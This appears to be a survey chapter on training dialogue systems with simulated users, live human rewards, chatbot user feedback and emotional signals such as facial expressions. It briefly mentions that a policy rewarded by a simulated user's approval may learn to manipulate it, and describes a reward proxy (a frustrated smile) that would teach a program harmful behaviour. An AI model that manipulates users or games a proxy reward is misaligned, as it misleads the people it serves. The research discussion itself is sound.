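In *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, Ai, Tetreault and Litman found a case in which a policy should not practise on the most realistic simulated user available. Their system taught physics by voice. To make students sound more certain, the policy had to decide when to tell them plainly whether an answer was right and when to be vague. The researchers had 130 real dialogues. One simulated student gave right or wrong answers, in a certain or uncertain tone, as often as real students had in the same situation. A second chose among those four kinds of answer with equal probability. A third picked any recorded answer at random, whatever the question.

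Each policy trained on 40,000 simulated dialogues and then taught the realistic student in 500 more. Ai and colleagues counted the dialogues in which the student was certain more often than the earlier median, so a policy no better than the original system would score about 250. The policy trained on the realistic student scored 222, and the one trained on the wholly random student scored 192. The policy trained on the student that gave four kinds of answer with equal probability scored 390.

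Sparse data is the likely explanation. About a quarter of the possible states never occurred in the real dialogues, so the realistic student rarely led the policy into them, and the policy never learned what to do there. The wholly random student got 90% of its answers wrong and so mainly explored remedial lessons that few students need. However, when Ai and colleagues averaged the students' certainty instead of counting dialogues above the median, the three policies were mostly indistinguishable. They did not test any of the policies on people.

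A test is supposed to predict what will happen with real users, and Ai's thesis accordingly concludes that simulated users need to be realistic for testing, though not always for training. Recognising realism is another problem. Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, asked 30 college students to read tutoring dialogues and say whether the student in each was a person or a computer. About 39% of the verdicts were right and 32% were wrong, and in the rest the judges couldn't tell.

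This result is less impressive than it sounds, because every simulated answer was something a real student had once said, so the judges could only go by how the answers fitted together. As a group, they ranked the sources in the expected order, with real students first and random answers last, but only the random answers differed significantly from the rest. A simulator can therefore seem human to judges and still be wrong about how people would react to a new policy.

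The people in the recordings may not be typical either. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compares 102 calls by recruited subjects to the Pittsburgh bus line with 200 calls by the public. The system gave an answer in 80.7% of the recruits' calls but only 67% of the public's. Members of the public interrupted more and asked for help more often, while the recruits talked more and persisted longer. A simulator fitted to recruits' calls will presumably also persist longer than real callers do.

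### What happened with real people

Schatzmann and Young's 2009 trial directly tested whether simulators predict anything. Thirty-six people held 216 conversations with three policies: one trained on the simulator with hand-written rules, one on the simulator fitted to data, and one on the fitted simulator with artificial recognition errors.

The simulators had ranked the first two policies correctly. The policy from the fitted simulator scored 83.15 with real users, against 72.21 for the policy from the hand-written one, and people found it easier to use. But the predicted scores were inaccurate. When recognition was nearly perfect, real conversations scored about 80, while the hand-written simulator predicted about 95 and the fitted one less than 60. The less accurate simulator had therefore produced the better policy, which fits the finding from the physics tutor that a simulator can be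 useful for training without being accurate.

The simulators also wrongly predicted that the third policy would benefit greatly from practising with recognition errors. With real people, it did worse on most measures than the policy trained without them. The researchers had assumed an error rate of 25%, close to the actual 28%, but they overestimated the harm errors would do, because real people coped with the system's mistakes much better than simulated ones did. The trial did not include the tuned hand-written policy, so it cannot show whether learning beats careful design.

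Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, trained their dialogue strategy with one simulated user and tested it with another. They were designing a music player for cars and had no working system to record, so six people hidden from view played the part of the system for 21 drivers in a driving simulator. Rieser and Lemon built both simulated users from this small set of recordings. The one for training grouped similar situations together and varied its behaviour more than the recorded drivers did, while the one for testing stayed closer to the recordings. They measured closeness by the KL divergence between the simulated users' replies and those of real users.

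The learned policy controlled when the system stopped asking questions and how many songs it showed on the screen. It was compared with a policy that imitated the average behaviour of the six hidden people. In simulation the learned policy scored 44 and the imitation −1,741. Seventeen people then held 204 conversations with the two systems, in which the learned policy scored 37.6 and the imitation −628.

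Those gaps come mostly from the reward, which peaked at about 15 songs on the screen and fell more and more steeply beyond that. When one person asked for blues, the imitating system displayed all 175 blues songs, and the conversation scored −6,577. The users' own ratings differed much less, though their average rating for how easy the task was still improved clearly, from 4.78 to 5.51.

For the learned policy, Rieser and Lemon found no significant difference between simulated and real conversations in reward, length or the number of songs shown. The imitating system needed 8.4 turns with simulated users but 5.9 with real ones. Real people tended to begin with the most specific thing they knew, such as the song's title, whereas simulated users mostly waited for the system to ask. Simulated and real conversations might have differed more in a real car, because the people in this trial typed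 their requests, which ruled out speech recognition errors.

### Language models as users

A language model can play a user from a written description, which removes most of the engineering that the agenda required. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues gave a model a customer's goal and had it talk to an AI agent working for a shop or an airline. A program then checked whether the agent had left the company's database in the right state. The description serves the same purpose as Scheffler and Young's table of goals, and the model produces the wording that earlier simulators left out.

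Simulated users have also returned to training. Standard RLHF gives a model little reason to ask a question now that would save trouble later. For *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues had a simulated user continue the conversation after each candidate reply, and rewarded the reply according to how things turned out. They then tested the result on 201 people, whose satisfaction rose by 17.6% while the time they spent fell by 10.4%. (When the simulated user's approval is itself the reward, a policy may also learn to manipulate it.)

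Chatbots that play users are also too cooperative, as earlier simulators were, because developers train them to be clear, patient and helpful, which many users are not. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues instead trained a model on the users' side of real conversations. When this model took over the user's role in mathematics and programming tasks, the success rate of the assistant GPT-4o fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), by Seshadri and colleagues, compared simulated customers with people from four countries on the shop tasks from *τ-bench*. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

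Both studies changed the simulator and kept the assistant, so researchers do use a form of the 2005 test. But they used it to examine the simulators, and *τ-bench* does not require developers to report results with a second simulated customer, so an agent can still be trained and graded with the same one. Swapping one chatbot for another may also be a weaker test than swapping a bigram user for Pietquin's, because chatbots are trained on similar text and towards similar ideas of helpfulness. If they would all answer four questions at once, only a person, or a model trained to behave like one, will reveal the problem with a policy that asks them.

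## People as live trainers

Live human reward is a positive or negative number that a person gives a system while watching it act. A live trainer can react to any action at any time, whereas callers to the Cambridge system judged a call once, after it had ended. Real people can also get tired and change their tastes, while a simulated user never tires and its tastes change only when a programmer changes them.

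Algorithms that learn from such numbers usually treat them like the reward in an MDP, a fixed function $R(s,a)$ that gives the same average amount for the same action in the same state. Points in a video game fit this description, but people's feedback often doesn't. Someone may laugh at a joke the first time and groan by the tenth, or praise a beginner's clumsy effort and criticise the same effort from an expert.

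### Cobot in the Living Room

An early and unusually public test took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world laid out as a mansion, where people chatted and typed "verbs" such as "hug" to act out gestures. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program of the same name that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people. At first the program only replied to people, mainly with statistics about who interacted with whom. In May 2000 the researchers let it speak unprompted.

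Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people it had not seen interact. Four actions started a topic. In two of them Cobot said it wanted to discuss sports or politics, and in the other two it quoted a sentence from the sports or politics section of the *Boston Globe*. The last two actions started a "roll call", a local game in which someone announces a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky" and everyone who agrees joins in.

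Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" to train Cobot. Hugs and spanks also counted, but for less. The program credited this feedback to Cobot's latest unprompted action and passed some of it back to earlier ones. This caused errors because Cobot also still answered questions, and a person who hugged it for a good answer unknowingly rewarded its last unprompted action instead.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 feedback events from 254 people, about one for every twenty actions. Most people soon lost interest, and 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. Fifteen gave it 50 times or more. One of these, whom the researchers called User M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

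### One person, one vote

Cobot learned a separate value function for each user from that user's feedback alone, and acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. People liked different things, and a single function for everyone would have had to learn these differences from very little data. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, put the number of training examples at under 700 a month. They also worried that people would stop giving feedback if it had no visible effect. They expected a few enthusiasts to provide most of the training, and did not want them to control Cobot's behaviour when other people were in the room.

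For the mixing method, they referred readers to Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton imagined a television that picks programmes for whoever is in the room, with a dial for each resident to reward it. One resident might habitually turn the dial twice as far as another, and adding up the rewards would give that person twice the influence. Shelton gave each person a limited vote instead:

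$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)\, v_s(x,a)}{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)}$$

Here $v_s(x,a)$ is the share of person $s$'s vote that goes to action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\alpha_s(x)$ is the effort that person puts into that situation. Doubling all of one person's rewards has no effect, and each person's efforts add up to 1 across all situations, so someone who cares most about the evening news can gain influence there only by giving it up elsewhere.

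A person's best vote depends on who else is voting. Suppose one resident wants only sport, and another wants an even mix of sport and films. The second resident should vote entirely for films, which balances the first resident's vote and produces the even mix. But if the first resident leaves and the second's vote stays the same, the television shows only films, even though the second resident wanted a mix. Shelton's method therefore stores an estimate of what each person wants and recalculates the votes when someone arrives or leaves. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which no one could get a better result by changing only their own vote.

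Standard reward models have no such protection. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes how preference datasets pool the judgements of many labellers who may want different things, and how the usual Bradley–Terry model fits one reward to all of them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) summarised the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users from their past conversations. About 50% seemed to want full answers and 36% concise ones, while the rest had no clear preference.

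Suppose that everyone with a preference about length judges the same number of pairs, each containing a long and a short answer, and chooses by length alone. The long answer wins 58% of the time, the fitted scores differ by 0.33, and a policy trained on those scores favours long answers for everyone. If the people who prefer short answers judge twice as many pairs as the others, the short answer wins 59% of the time and the policy favours short answers for everyone, even though most of the people judging still prefer long ones.

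Cobot's design avoided both results at a considerable price. A pooled model can use what it learns from one person to serve the next, whereas Cobot started from nothing with each user. For most of the 254, it learned a policy close to choosing at random. (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes getting more out of each judgement by also recording how long it took, since people tend to decide faster when the difference matters more to them.)

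### Why the reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell, whereas a rising average is the usual sign of successful reinforcement learning. Users also gave less feedback in total, counting both rewards and punishments.

Isbell and colleagues gave two explanations. The first was that people's tastes drifted. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a new feature that amused them could later irritate them. The second was that people whose preferences Cobot had learned saw little reason to keep rewarding it, or to punish an occasional mistake. Suppose Cobot at first pleases someone with 30% of its actions, and that person rewards half of those with one point. The average reward is 0.15 per action. If Cobot later pleases the same person with 90% of its actions, but only one pleasing action in ten earns a point, the average falls to 0.09, even though Cobot pleases them three times as often.

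The evidence for the second explanation came from User M and another keen trainer, User S. Cobot learned to start roll calls for M with a probability of 0.99, and to make social comments for S with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. Yet both trainers gave feedback less often over time. They may have been either satisfied or tired of training, and the log would look much the same in both cases. Returning Cobot to random behaviour in their presence might have shown which was true, because a satisfied trainer would then have had a reason to start giving feedback again.

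Since average reward had been ruled out as a measure, the researchers checked whether Cobot's behaviour matched the feedback. For M, Cobot's actions fell in almost exactly the same order whether ranked by the reward they earned, by how strongly the policy favoured them or by how often Cobot took them when M was present. This shows that the algorithm worked, but not that M enjoyed the Living Room any more than before.

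An apparent change of taste can be a fixed preference that depends on recent events. User O particularly disliked roll calls when there had been several already or when Cobot repeated an old one. Cobot could learn this because its description of the state included recent roll calls. To learn about boredom that built up over months, it would have needed a description that covered months.

### Teaching Sophie to bake

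In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied trainers under more controlled conditions. Eighteen people played a video game in which they tried to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another, and learned by Q-learning in a world of about 10,000 states. Teachers could use the mouse at any moment to send a reward between −1 and 1. They could first click on an object to show that the reward was about it, but the algorithm ignored this information and only the researchers used it. Teachers could train Sophie for as long as they liked, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well it then baked alone.

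The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Eight of the 18 gave most of their object rewards to something other than the object Sophie had last used. In a stricter test, the researchers counted rewards for a bowl or tray sitting empty on the shelf. They reasoned that such a reward could only mean "use this", because an empty bowl there is not progress towards a cake. Fifteen people gave at least one. The algorithm, however, applied each reward to what Sophie had just done. If Sophie had just put the flour back on the shelf, a reward meant to draw attention to the bowl taught Sophie to repeat that action.

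People also praised more than they criticised. On average 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people did so even in the first quarter of training, before there was much to praise. Some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Criticism may also have seemed useless, because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it.

Feedback rose during the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to decline, as it had with Cobot. Teachers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one per action. They said they had realised their feedback was working, even though the improvement showed only when Sophie started again after a failure. Many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. Feedback may have declined with Cobot but not with Sophie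 because Sophie's teachers were working for money on an unfinished task and could stop when it was done, whereas Cobot's trainers met it again and again after it had learned what they liked.

The researchers began follow-up studies that gave people more ways to communicate. They added a separate mouse button for guidance, a way to encourage Sophie without judging any particular action, and an "undo" response that let people see their criticism take effect.

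### Feedback that depends on the learner

Other researchers took their ideas from animal training. In 2002 Bruce Blumberg and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab presented *Integrated Learning for Interactive Synthetic Characters*, which described an animated dog that people could teach by clicker training. A dog trainer clicks at the moment the dog does the right thing, then gives it a treat. Trainers also use shaping, which means rewarding rough attempts at first and then only better ones. The same action can therefore earn a treat early in training and nothing later, which makes the feedback inconsistent for an algorithm designed for fixed rewards.

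MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether ordinary people do this too. They asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers had fixed the dog's moves in advance. Its first two runs were bad (straight across the green), alright (a safe but slow route) or good (the shortest safe route). On the third run, every dog took the slow, safe route. The table shows how people rated the first step of that run, on a scale from −50 to 50.

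| Dog's first two runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step in the same place earned praise from most trainers whose dog had been bad, and criticism from most of the others. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a')$$

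$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent behaves as usual, so the advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 6 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 6, and deserves praise, if the agent nearly always takes the worst action, but its advantage is about −4 if the agent nearly always takes the best. The best action's advantage falls from about 10 to nearly 0 as the agent adopts it, just as Cobot's trainers gave less feedback once they were satisfied.

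Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback $f$ directly to change the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Praise makes an action more probable, and criticism makes it less probable. If the feedback equals the advantage, these updates follow the gradient of the expected return on average, and the policy settles at a local optimum. Subtracting the baseline $V^\pi(s)$ doesn't change the average update, because the baseline is the same for every action in a state and the action probabilities must add up to 1. Silence counts as zero feedback, so it leaves the policy unchanged. By contrast, an algorithm that averages past rewards gradually lowers its estimate of a good action when the trainer falls silent, and may unlearn it.

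The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the advantage function. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18.3. They also punished the dog that had got worse slightly less than the dog that had stayed the same, though the difference was not significant. Perhaps some were annoyed that the dog, whose moves were fixed, ignored their earlier criticism. Trainers may compare what the learner does with what they think it should have learned by now, rather than with what it usually does.

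With COACH, a real robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the strategies that COACH was designed for. With TAMER, the comparison method, one weak reward after many strong ones could lower the predicted score of a correct action so far that the robot abandoned it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep networks, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a variant converges under advantage feedback.

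Preference comparisons avoid part of the problem because the labeller compares two answers, rather than comparing one answer with a memory of how the model usually behaves. People who react to a single answer during a conversation have no second answer to use as a fixed reference.

### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Developers of language models have recently returned to live reactions, which chatbots receive in huge numbers. Jin and colleagues classified the messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% were further attempts at the same request with a correction or other feedback, and 1.25% expressed praise. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a sample from the same collection, 17% of follow-up messages were negative, 1% positive and 82% neither. Sophie's teachers had praised more than twice as often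 as they criticised, but they were trying to teach, whereas chatbot users are trying to get something done and can move on when they have it. Most of the neutral messages that Peng and colleagues checked were new, unrelated requests.

Complaints can also mislead, because a user may well object when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000. The corrections raised their smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% in tests where refusing was the right answer, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% in tests where the right answer was to help with a harmless request. The researchers also found that with the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users gave a better reward model, which is a good reason not to let users like User M supply most of the feedback.

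Corrections carry more information than a hug or a spank. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its answer in light of the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer the new version. For requests without useful feedback, a reward model scored candidate answers using a written summary of what that user liked. Like Cobot, this method adapts to individual users, but one shared model uses all the summaries, so it doesn't have to learn each person's tastes from scratch. The approach outperformed comparable methods that ignored the feedback or the user. However, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with answers from the model they were training, so each complaint was about ChatGPT's answer rather than the one that replaced it.

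*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the follow-up message in another way. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a whole sentence and complains. The method measures how the complaint changes the probability the model gives each word of that answer. If the complaint lowers a word's probability, the method makes the model less likely to produce that word. Like the advantage, this signal is relative to the current policy.

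It is still unclear how much such methods help. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

Simpler signals are still in use too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, which are similar to Cobot's hugs. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of these reactions from live users. The developers used it only alongside other checks, because alone it would mainly have rewarded a positive tone. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the code-editor company Cursor learns from the suggestions that programmers accept or reject, in a system that handles over 400 million requests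 a day. Cursor also retrains another of its models on user reactions about every five hours. With such short cycles, people are nearly always reacting to something close to the current policy. Neither Cobot's developers nor anyone working from old recordings could arrange this for a language model.

### Keeping up with changing preferences

Fresh data also helps when tastes change. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes giving older judgements exponentially less weight. If a judgement loses half its weight every month, one from three months ago counts an eighth as much as one from today. This weighting provably bounds the loss from drift, whereas standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, gets worse. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses an explicit memory of each user's preferences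 and revises an entry when feedback contradicts it, such as when someone's favourite drink changes.

Any system that learns from a user's feedback lags behind changes in their preferences, because the feedback arrives only after the system has acted on the old preference. *PREFER* (2026) shows this delay in a system that summarises product reviews for a simulated reader whose interest moves from one aspect of a product to another. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that didn't, since it was less likely to keep showing the reader what had worked before. In *PEARL* (2026), three-quarters of the simulated users gradually reversed their preferences and then kept the new ones. A method that explored more during the change finished 3.6 points ahead of a greedy one.

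The *PEARL* simulations assume that preferences settle after a period of change. That is plausible for someone who has changed jobs or learned to program, but less so for the boredom that Isbell and colleagues described, in which users eventually tire of each new joke. The system then has to keep exploring indefinitely, and each experiment uses up some of the user's patience.

Discounting old feedback also conflicts with the other lesson from Cobot, that satisfied people may fall silent. Their praise then counts for less over time, while new complaints count in full. A system that treats silence as missing data could therefore drop a behaviour that most of its users still like. Su and colleagues' telephone system asked callers for feedback when it was unsure of the outcome, and occasionally asking quiet users in the same way would show whether they were content, bored or gone.

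## Emotional expression as a training signal

Cobot's users had to type "reward" or "punish" to train it, and most of them soon stopped. People's faces and voices change whether or not they are trying to teach anything, so a system that could read them would get feedback without asking for it. An affective signal is evidence of a person's emotional state, such as a facial expression, a tone of voice or a change in the skin's electrical conductivity. Such signals are plentiful but ambiguous, and a policy trained on them also learns from the ones the system misreads.

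### Picard's piano teacher

Picard's 1995 report sorted computers by whether they could recognise emotion and whether they could express it. A computer that only expresses emotion might show a smiling face when someone inserts a disk, as the Macintosh did. One that only recognises emotion could adjust to a person's mood without displaying its own. Picard's 1997 book, also called *Affective Computing*, added the ability to respond intelligently to recognised emotions.

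Her example was a computer that gives piano lessons. If the pupil plays well and looks pleased, the computer offers harder exercises. If the pupil makes many mistakes and looks frustrated, it slows down and offers encouragement. Distress without mistakes is harder to interpret, since the pupil might be bothered by a stuck key or moved by the requiem they are playing. The computer aims to maximise pleasure and interest and minimise distress, which amounts to a reward function stated in words.

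Picard proposed inferring emotions with a hidden Markov model. In this model, a person is always in one of a few states, such as interest, distress or joy, and moves between them with certain probabilities. Nobody can observe the state, but each state makes some signs, such as a rise in vocal pitch, more likely than others. The computer works out which sequence of states best explains the signs. Picard also mentioned POMDPs, which add rewards for actions, about five years before Roy and colleagues used them to handle uncertainty in dialogue.

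### Smiling in frustration

The 1995 report distinguishes a person's emotional state from the part they consciously experience, and both from what they express. In training, what the sensor infers and what the person would endorse on reflection can also differ from these and from each other.

Suppose a word processor moves someone's picture to the wrong page for the third time, and the person smiles in frustration. Software that analyses the camera image gives the smile a high score for amusement. Asked later, the person would say that the program should never do that again. If the amusement score is the reward, the program learns to keep moving pictures to the wrong page.

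People often smile when they are frustrated. In *Acted vs. Natural Frustration and Delight* (2011), Mohammed Hoque and Rosalind Picard asked people to act out frustration, and in 90% of cases they did not smile. When the researchers gave people a task that really was frustrating, 90% smiled. A smile alone is therefore weak evidence that someone is pleased. If people smile in 90% of frustrating moments and 95% of pleasant ones, and the two are equally common, seeing a smile raises the probability that the moment is pleasant from 50% to about 51%.

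A better sensor would correct the inference but would not settle what to reward. A piano pupil frustrated by a hard passage may be glad a week later that the teaching program did not switch to an easier one. The owner of the wandering picture may be just as frustrated, but will not be glad of it later. A sensor that read their frustration perfectly would still give both programs the same reward.

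### Detecting frustration and responding to it

In 2000 Picard described two ways for people to communicate emotion to a machine. With self-report, they stop what they are doing and report how they feel. Her colleague Matt Norwood attached thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the laboratory's coffee machine and recorded which of its 31 operating states the machine was in whenever someone pressed one. With concurrent expression, sensors pick up signs of emotion while people carry on with the task. Picard thought the two methods complemented each other, but she noted that students in earlier classroom studies who were supposed to press a button when confused forgot to, because they were concentrating on whatever had confused them.

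To record real frustration, her group had people race through easy visual puzzles for a $100 prize while the mouse occasionally seemed to stick. Raul Fernandez fitted hidden Markov models to each person's skin conductivity and blood volume pressure. For 21 of the 24 people, the models distinguished episodes with a sticking mouse from smooth ones significantly better than chance. But the labels recorded only whether the mouse was sticking, so the models may partly have detected surprise rather than frustration.

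A second experiment tested how a computer should respond. Seventy people played a dull game, 36 of them with simulated network delays. Each player then exchanged typed messages with one of three programs. The first asked only about the game, the second also asked about the player's feelings, and the third did both and offered sympathy, with replies such as "Sorry to hear your experience wasn't better". Everyone then had to play again for at least three minutes. Those who had received sympathy played significantly longer than the others, whether or not they had had delays.

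Picard's group interpreted longer play as reduced frustration, because people tend to avoid someone who has just annoyed them. The inference is reasonable, but playing a boring game for longer is not obviously good for the player, and Picard herself worried that companies might soothe customers instead of fixing products. The program learned of people's frustration by asking about it, and it followed a fixed strategy. Picard considered it riskier to let a system adapt itself to affective feedback than to pass the feedback to a designer, since few systems of the time could adapt without making people more frustrated.

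### From a camera to a policy update

In *Affect and Learning* (2007), Broekens used a person's facial expressions to help train a simulated robot. The person watched the robot learning a task and reacted in front of a camera. Software classified each expression as positive or negative, and the program added the result to the robot's reward from the task. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each expression had a fixed numerical value, and nine stickers on the person's face helped the software recognise the expressions. The robot learned significantly faster than one that received only the task reward.

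This shows that a learning algorithm can get useful information from facial expressions. The comparison can't show that they work better than button presses, because the robot without a human observer received no human feedback at all.

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, used natural expressions. Their furry robot, about the size of a teddy bear, played a Spanish vocabulary game with children aged three to five. A phone beside the robot ran commercial software that scored the child's face 20 times a second for valence (how positive the expression was, from −100 to 100) and engagement (from 0 to 100). The program smoothed these scores and combined them into a reward:

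$$r = 0.4 \times \frac{\text{valence} + 100}{2} + 0.6 \times \text{engagement}$$

A fairly happy child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 70 gives a reward of 66. A less happy but more absorbed child with a valence of −20 and an engagement of 90 gives 70. The child's face doesn't determine how much each measure should count, so the researchers had to choose the weights, 0.4 for valence and 0.6 for engagement.

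The robot had seven possible responses, including an excited cheer, a yawn with "I'm tired", and doing nothing. The program distinguished 24 states, defined by the child's valence and engagement, whether the child had recently touched the tablet, and whether the child had answered correctly. After each response, the program updated its estimate of that response's value with SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that uses the value of the response the robot makes next instead of the value of the best one available. If a response turned out better than expected, the robot became more likely to choose it when that child was in the same state again.

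Over two months, valence rose by 7 points on average among nine children whose robot learned in this way and fell by 18 points among nine whose robot kept its initial policy. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.025), but the two groups' valence did not differ significantly in either the first or the last session. Engagement made up most of the reward, but the robot's gestures hardly affected it, except for the yawn, which lowered engagement and raised valence.

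The difference may have come from variety rather than from learning from faces. The personalised robot chose its responses at random 75% of the time in the first session and 25% from the third session on, so it was less repetitive than the other robot, and small children may have preferred that. A comparison with a robot that varied its responses without learning would have tested this. The same software supplied both the reward and the measure of success, so any error in reading a child's face would have affected both in the same way. Gordon and colleagues found that the children learned some Spanish words, but did not report that the personalised robot taught them more.

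### Treating a face as a forecast

An expression can also help a system predict a reward without serving as the reward itself. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) used expressions this way in *Face valuing*, in a simulated task inspired by artificial hands. The agent had to choose a grip that suited an object and then move towards the object. If the user disliked the choice, they pressed a button, which gave a reward of −5 and sent the agent back to the start. All other rewards were zero.

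The agent observed 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and learned how much future reward each arrangement of these points predicted. If a frown usually came just before a button press, the agent learned to predict a loss from a frown, and it could change grip before the user reached for the button. It did this without classifying the frown as sadness or annoyance. If a user smiled in frustration before pressing the button, the agent would have learned to predict a loss from a smile.

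In the harder of two experiments, every attempt involved a new object. Over 15 attempts, the user pressed the button 137.4 times on average with the face-reading agent, compared with 623.6 times with an agent that learned from the button alone. But the button-only agent identified objects only by number, so it could not apply what it had learned when no object came back. The face-reading agent observed neither the object nor its own grip. It learned to switch from one grip to the next until the user's expression signalled it to go ahead. When there were only two grips and the objects recurred, the button-only agent did better.

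All the results came from one trained user, who did not know which agent was running. The researchers had asked this user to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions. The experiment therefore shows that deliberate facial expressions can be a convenient way to control an agent. It provides little evidence about the expressions of people who aren't trying to communicate.

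*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* studied 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam who trained an agent to play a version of *Super Mario*. The researchers used a neural network to predict from the visitors' faces whether their explicit feedback was positive or negative. Its predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told that their expressions would count. People who know that a machine is learning from their faces make their expressions easier to read, but this takes some of the effort that the camera was supposed to save them.

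### Sketches and conversations

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) recorded people's faces as they looked at drawings by Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws cats, crabs and other objects stroke by stroke. To check what the expressions meant, they first ran a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches. Ratings of quality rose with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and fell with sadness and concentration. Concentration was a bad sign here because people frowned at drawings they couldn't make out, though in a piano lesson it would probably be a good one.

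The researchers then collected reactions from 28 people to 334 sketches. Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a code of 128 numbers, and a second network learned to predict people's reactions from this code. A third network learned to alter codes to improve the predicted reaction, with a gate that controlled how far it could move each code from the original. The second network is, in effect, a reward model. Sketch RNN did not change, and the method used no reinforcement learning. Between 63 and 69 examples of each kind of object were enough, probably because the network only had to learn about a short code instead of a whole drawing.

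In a blind test with 76 new people, the altered sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also moved in the intended direction, but not significantly. In a second test, 79 people chose between sketches and preferred the altered ones 2,843 times to 1,770, or 62% of the time. That result is good evidence that training on an affective signal can produce output that people actually prefer, because these choices played no part in the training and could have contradicted the expressions. (The reported significance is somewhat exaggerated, since each person made many choices.)

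Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that the signal was noisy. People smiled at the idea of a machine drawing, at their own faces in the webcam window and, in one case, broadly at a scribble. They also looked sadder and appeared to concentrate less as they saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session. Cobot had a similar problem with bored users, but here it arose within a single session.

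A year later, Natasha Jaques, Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved from faces to text in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They recorded people's conversations with chatbots and afterwards computed several rewards from the transcripts, including how positive the user's words were, how much the user laughed in writing and how long the conversation lasted. This let them try a new reward without collecting new conversations. To train safely on old recordings, they used the KL penalty from the earlier music work. When people talked to the resulting chatbots and rated qualities such as fluency and empathy, the method clearly outperformed earlier ways of learning from recorded data.

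Emotional signals in text can be collected without a camera, but they are still ambiguous. People type "haha" out of politeness or embarrassment, and a conversation can be long because it is enjoyable or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding. The choice of signal for the sketches was supported by a pilot, whereas the choice to reward long conversations rests mainly on the researchers' own interpretation of length.

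### Do faces reveal emotions?

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, makes the most thorough case against reading emotions from faces. They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they found that expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal between cultures, situations, and even people in the same situation. One expression can also accompany several emotions. Someone who scowls may be angry or trying to follow an argument.

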